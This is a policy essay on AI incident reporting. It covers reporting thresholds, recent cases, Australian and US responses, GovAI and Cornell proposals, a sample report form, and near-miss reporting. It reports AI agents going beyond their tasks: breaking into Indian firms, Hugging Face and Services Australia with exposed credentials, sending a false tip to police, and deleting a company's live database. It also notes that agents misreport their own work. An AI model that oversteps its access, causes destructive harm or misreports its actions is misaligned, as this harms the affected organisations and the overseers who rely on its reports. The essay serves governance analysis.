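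There are good reasons not to require companies to report such losses. The company bears most of the cost and already has an incentive to prevent a repeat. It can also agree with its suppliers on who pays for what and who must notify whom. The European Commission makes the related argument that, without a high threshold, authorities would receive many reports that require no action.

Reporting could take considerable time. A company running 1,000 coding sessions a day would have about 140 cases of hard-to-reverse damage in a year of 260 working days, at the rate Tang and colleagues found. If each report took five hours, the company would spend 700 hours a year on reporting. Many of these cases would be of little interest to anyone outside the company.

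Duplicate reports are already a problem. If an agent at a European electricity supplier leaked customer data and disabled the billing system, the supplier could have to notify the data protection authority, send three successive reports to the cybersecurity authority and inform its customers. The AI Act is meant to limit such overlaps, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the draft reporting form has a field for reports made under other laws. The company still has to write each report, though the field helps the authority connect them.

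The argument against leaving this gap in the law is that a company may have an incentive to fix a problem but none to disclose it. PocketOS's loss exposed a weakness in Railway's API that affected other Railway customers. They learned about it because Jer Crane chose to post about it on X, and Railway changed the API within days. A founder who feared losing customers might have stayed silent, and a private settlement could have barred him from speaking.

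Contracts also do little for people who are not party to them. The drivers who arrived to collect their rental cars had no contract with PocketOS, Cursor or Railway. Mandatory reports would also help researchers by making the count of failures depend less on who chooses to post about them online, though the reports would not give them a failure rate.

The argument from cost mainly counts against a low threshold. The EU already requires cloud providers to report direct losses above €500,000 or 5% of turnover, even if there was no attacker and no personal data leaked. A similar threshold for all deployers would exclude the developer's $2,400 cloud bill and nearly all of the 140 coding failures. It would include the furniture maker if its turnover were below €8 million. However, it would not cover near misses, and a company could avoid reporting by underestimating its loss.

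## Agents that entered other organisations' systems, and the new reporting rules

A company can report only the incidents it knows about. On 15 October 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, warned of break-ins that none of the affected organisations had noticed. The warning, one of CERT-In's *Advisories*, describes AI agents that reached live systems in India and read business records, some of them confidential or personal. AI developers were running the agents for research and testing when the agents went beyond their tasks, and CERT-In learned of the break-ins from the developers.

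### The Indian cases

The agents got in using known methods. They used passwords and keys that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code, and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. Agents also reused the same exposed credential in separate operations, so an organisation that isn't told about an intrusion remains vulnerable to the next agent.

CERT-In did not name any of the companies, but a senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither responded to the newspaper. One of the victims was an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, that did back-office work for an American company. Agents working with the American company's data went on to enter systems linked to the Indian firm. This could have happened even if the Indian firm had banned AI agents from its own offices.

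The official also said the damage was limited because the developers had raised the alarm in time. That is hard to check, since nobody has published when the agents got in or when the developers noticed. After an alert, the owner of a system can change its passwords but can't reverse the disclosure of a confidential file that an agent has already read.

Indian organisations must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. The organisations in these cases did not notice the access, so the deadline never took effect. CERT-In now recommends, but does not require, that developers promptly notify it and the affected organisation whenever an agent accesses a real system.

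### Hugging Face and Services Australia

In two better-documented cases from 2026, the agents belonged to OpenAI. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

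In the Australian case, Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance system Medicare, did not notice the intrusion. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into the agency's Medicare statistics portal and some other government systems. OpenAI discovered this in August while checking for unwanted model behaviour. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays a BBC report, the company emailed a general government address on 10 September, and the message took several more days to reach the national cybersecurity centre. The portal held statistics that the government considers non-sensitive, and there is no sign that the agent obtained patients' records.

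In a third case, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| Organisation affected | Agent acted | Developer found out | Organisation found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, before the developer |
| Services Australia | June | August | After an email on 10 September |
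| Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

A reporting deadline shortens only the delay after a developer discovers the access. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have known roughly a month earlier. The Philadelphia police would have known a few days earlier at most under the same rule, because nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic noticed anything. To shorten the delay before discovery, a developer has to check its agents' logs more often.

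Late notice also makes an investigation harder. OpenAI's email arrived between 72 and 101 days after the agent's visit, depending on the day in June. An organisation that deletes its access logs after 60 days would already have lost its logs of the visit. CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days.

### Why the law did not require a report

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The threshold depends mainly on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and a break-in at a software company usually involves none of them.

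Other places have similar gaps. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Fischer and Presta (2026) note that the laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027 use essentially the same definition as California's. In their view, no escape by an agent has clearly met it so far. The EU's AI Office considered OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident insufficient and opened an investigation, although whether the company had to report is still unclear. In non-binding guidance, the European Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

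Criminal law was also hard to apply. The US computer crime statute requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without permission, which is difficult to show if an agent did something nobody had asked for. In Australia, the agent broke no current law, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on Head Topics, a site that republishes news reports. The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

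According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches and would welcome a law requiring them to do so. Their support is plausible, since a common rule would also bind competitors that stay silent. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

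The disclosed cases do not show how many others there were. They became public because a developer searched its logs and chose to disclose what it found, or because a victim with good security staff noticed an intruder.

### What Australia has decided

On 10 November 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Services Australia incident. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings. One recommendation is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes this wording, although its title suggests that Australia has decided to make reporting mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates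 no new duty and gives no start date.

| Announced by the government | Still to be considered |
|---|---|
| A regulator that can evaluate AI models and impose penalties | A duty to report AI safety incidents within a set time |
| National AI standards by the end of 2026 | Six duties for AI companies, such as managing serious risks and allowing independent assessments |
| A bill in 2027 with mandatory safety requirements | Criminal penalties, including for failing to prevent harm by a model |

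Albanese went further than the recommendation by saying the new standards would prescribe how companies notify the government. A duty to report therefore seems likely, but nobody has said how soon companies would have to report. Head Topics says companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing a Guardian report, lists the six duties, which would apply to AI companies. A mining firm or an online shop that only uses an agent would apparently have no new duty, but it might benefit if a developer had to tell it that somebody else's agent had been in its systems.

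### The White House demand and the federal practices

In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this. The demand seems to rest on political pressure because, as Fischer and Presta write, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events.

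The day after Michael's appointment, the standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that their central term, "super intelligence control incident", means that an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and thereby gets around the rules, controls or security measures its operator had set up to limit the task or keep people in charge. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A near miss is an event that falls short of such an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

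The definition excludes events caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, such as those in planted text. That makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a model misbehaves without provocation. The distinction matters much less to the victim, who has to replace the same passwords in either case.

The practices are more demanding about how developers respond after an incident. Developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart the system. They can share what they learn about incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

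The definition's wording might well cover the deletion of PocketOS's database. But the practices apply to agents in training and evaluation, so neither PocketOS nor Anysphere would have had a reason to consult them.

### Three views of what to change

GovAI wants to widen the existing duties of the largest developers, while the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University focuses on the agents in use. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise a memo they wrote for the lab in response to New York's new law, which covers models based on how much money and computing power went into training them. They argue that these amounts are a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. A small model with access to a payment system can do more damage than a large one that only answers questions.

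Fischer and Presta describe where the present arrangements fall short, which helps to show what the other two would change.

| | Present gaps, according to Fischer and Presta | GovAI's proposal | Matias and Zhang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, largely at their own discretion | Developers of the most advanced models | Companies throughout the chain that supplies and deploys a model |
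| What triggers a report | Definitions too narrow for any agent escape so far | Near misses as well as harm, including in training, testing and internal use | Criteria that reflect the agent's autonomy, its tools and where it works |
| Who investigates | The company, or outsiders it admits | Independent investigators, if the event is serious enough | Analysts who follow a common standard and document conflicts of interest |
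| What others learn | What the company chooses to publish | Lessons that developers must share across the industry | Incident reports and later analyses in a standard form |

GovAI also proposes specifying which data developers must preserve, requiring them to plan a fix for each failure, and checking that they carry out those plans. These measures would have helped after the Hugging Face incident. The EU's rules did not require an outside investigation, and the one that took place was voluntary and limited, so it left important questions unanswered.

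GovAI's proposal for more reliable attribution of agents addresses a weakness that both India and Australia exposed. If every request from an agent carried an identifier traceable to its developer, a victim could find out whom to call. But an agent that uses a stolen password may look like an ordinary employee, so an identifier helps only if the agent cannot remove it.

### Failures at ordinary deployers

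Three failures show how far these ideas apply. A coding agent deletes a small company's database. At a financial services firm, an agent exports 45,000 customer records after a request that looks like routine administration. Wang and colleagues found this case in the incident databases. In a chemical plant, an agent chooses a dangerous set point, and the safety function shuts the reactor down.

GovAI's changes would probably cover none of the three cases. The duty to report would stay with the model's developer, which may never learn that a customer's agent deleted something at a cloud provider or that a plant stopped. The federal practices would leave out the exported records for the further reason that an outsider had directed the agent. Australia's plans would likewise apply to AI companies.

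Matias and Zhang's criteria could cover all three cases, since each agent acted by itself through consequential tools. But they would also cover almost every agent a company puts to useful work. Without a threshold for harm, a state office could receive thousands of reports about minor errors, such as wrongly renamed files. A minimum loss for reporting, like the one the EU sets for cloud providers, would exclude most of those reports, but also the reactor case, where the safety function prevented any loss.

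Their argument is stronger for open models, which a company can download and run on its own computers. The developer of such a model cannot see what the agents do, so it cannot carry out the kind of internal review that uncovered the Indian and Australian cases. If a factory runs an open model, any mistake its staff miss will probably go unnoticed. Criminals will not report their own use of agents either, and CERT-In found some using publicly available agent tools against Indian organisations.

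A reasonable division of duties would require developers to report escapes by their own agents and to tell every organisation those agents reached. Deployers would have to report serious harm to outsiders, whichever law covers that harm now, and could report other incidents voluntarily. Voluntary reporting would work only if busy employees were willing to fill in the form.

### What a useful report would contain

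Public databases describe the harm and the system fairly well, but contain little about how the agent and the people around it worked together. According to Wang and colleagues, neither of the two large databases they used has a field for how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether there was an approval step, whether the result could be undone, or who bore the harm.

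The autonomy level of each incident had to be inferred from news reports, so it is only a rough measure. Of 60 incidents in which people could see a problem but had no real opportunity to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. Press cases cannot give a failure rate, but these suggest that a stop button is likely to come too late when a system is highly autonomous.

A form built on their list could fit on one page. The table shows the form completed for the PocketOS incident, one of the best-documented failures of a business agent, with added fields for the task, permissions, times and number of similar runs.

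| Field | Entry for PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Task, and what the agent did instead | Routine work on a test copy; deleted the live database |
| Model and agent product | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor |
| Permissions | A token for the whole hosting account, created for managing web domains |
| Approval settings | No confirmation at the hosting company; Cursor's setting unknown |
| Actions since a person was last involved | Unknown |
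| Time available to stop it | About nine seconds |
| Could anyone undo it? | Yes, after about two days, from the hosting company's own backup |
| Who bore the harm | PocketOS, the car rental companies and their customers |
| When it happened, and when the company noticed | 24 April 2026; within ten minutes |
| Similar tasks the agent had run before | Unknown |

Despite the publicity, three of the ten entries are still wholly or partly blank. Two of them would show whether PocketOS had switched off a safeguard. The third would make it possible to estimate a failure rate. One deletion in 20 similar tasks would be a reason to stop using the agent, while one in 200,000 might lead a company to improve its backups and keep using it.

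Software could fill in much of the form from a good log, which already holds the permissions, the approval settings, the times and the number of actions since the last human input. The agent should not write the report, because agents often misreport their own work. Matias and Zhang also argue that current training methods give models an incentive to mislead investigators.

A person has to fill in the remaining fields, but this doesn't require a long investigation. If the first report takes 15 minutes, a company with 140 cases of hard-to-reverse damage a year, as in the earlier example, would spend 35 hours on them instead of 700. An analysis of the cause could follow later for the few cases that matter to others. If people have to state the cause within three days, they may make an easy guess such as "user error".

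Reports from factories would need a few more entries, such as which safety function acted, how long the machine took to stop and whether anyone was within reach. An investigator could then recognise the same weakness in a robot cell and a chemical plant. Some entries should stay out of the public version for a while. For example, a description of a token that grants too much access is useful to other customers of the same supplier, but also to thieves until the supplier has changed the token.

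### Confidential near-miss reporting

One model for collecting reports of close calls is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air travel regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. If someone broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty. The system excludes accidents and crimes, because investigators have to be able to deal with those openly.

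People who file reports therefore benefit from doing so, and the agency that receives the reports cannot punish them. AI developers and deployers have a similar reason to stay quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. GovAI proposes testing legal protection for companies that report early.

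Pooling the reports could reveal patterns that no single company can see. If an agent came close to deleting the wrong system once every ten years at each of 500 companies, each company would regard it as a freak event. A shared collection would receive about one report a week, and an analyst would soon notice if most of them involved the same cloud provider. The benefit may be greatest in manufacturing, where accidents are rare and companies publish little. Pooled reports would count near misses that now go uncounted, such as a robot swinging through an empty walkway.

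Aviation also had advantages that companies with AI agents lack. Airlines fly a small number of aircraft types for decades, so a report from last year still applies. An agent may run on a different model by the time anyone reads about its mistake, although its permissions and approval settings often stay the same. Crews also share an understanding of what a close call is. If every agent command that a checking program refused counted as a near miss, a single plant could file more reports than the system could handle. Companies could instead report cases in which only one barrier remained or only luck prevented harm.

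Confidential reports should not replace formal notification. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety knowledge from formal notice to an authority. A near-miss reporting system is a form of knowledge sharing.

The main objection is that confidentiality could protect a negligent company. A developer might report an escape in confidence, receive legal protection and never tell the organisation whose files its agent had read. The agent would still have entered the Noida firm's systems, and the firm would still have a password to change, even though the developer might see the event as a near miss because nothing was damaged. Protection should therefore depend on telling the affected organisation first, and should cover only the report itself, so that anyone who suffered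 a loss can still sue using the developer's logs.
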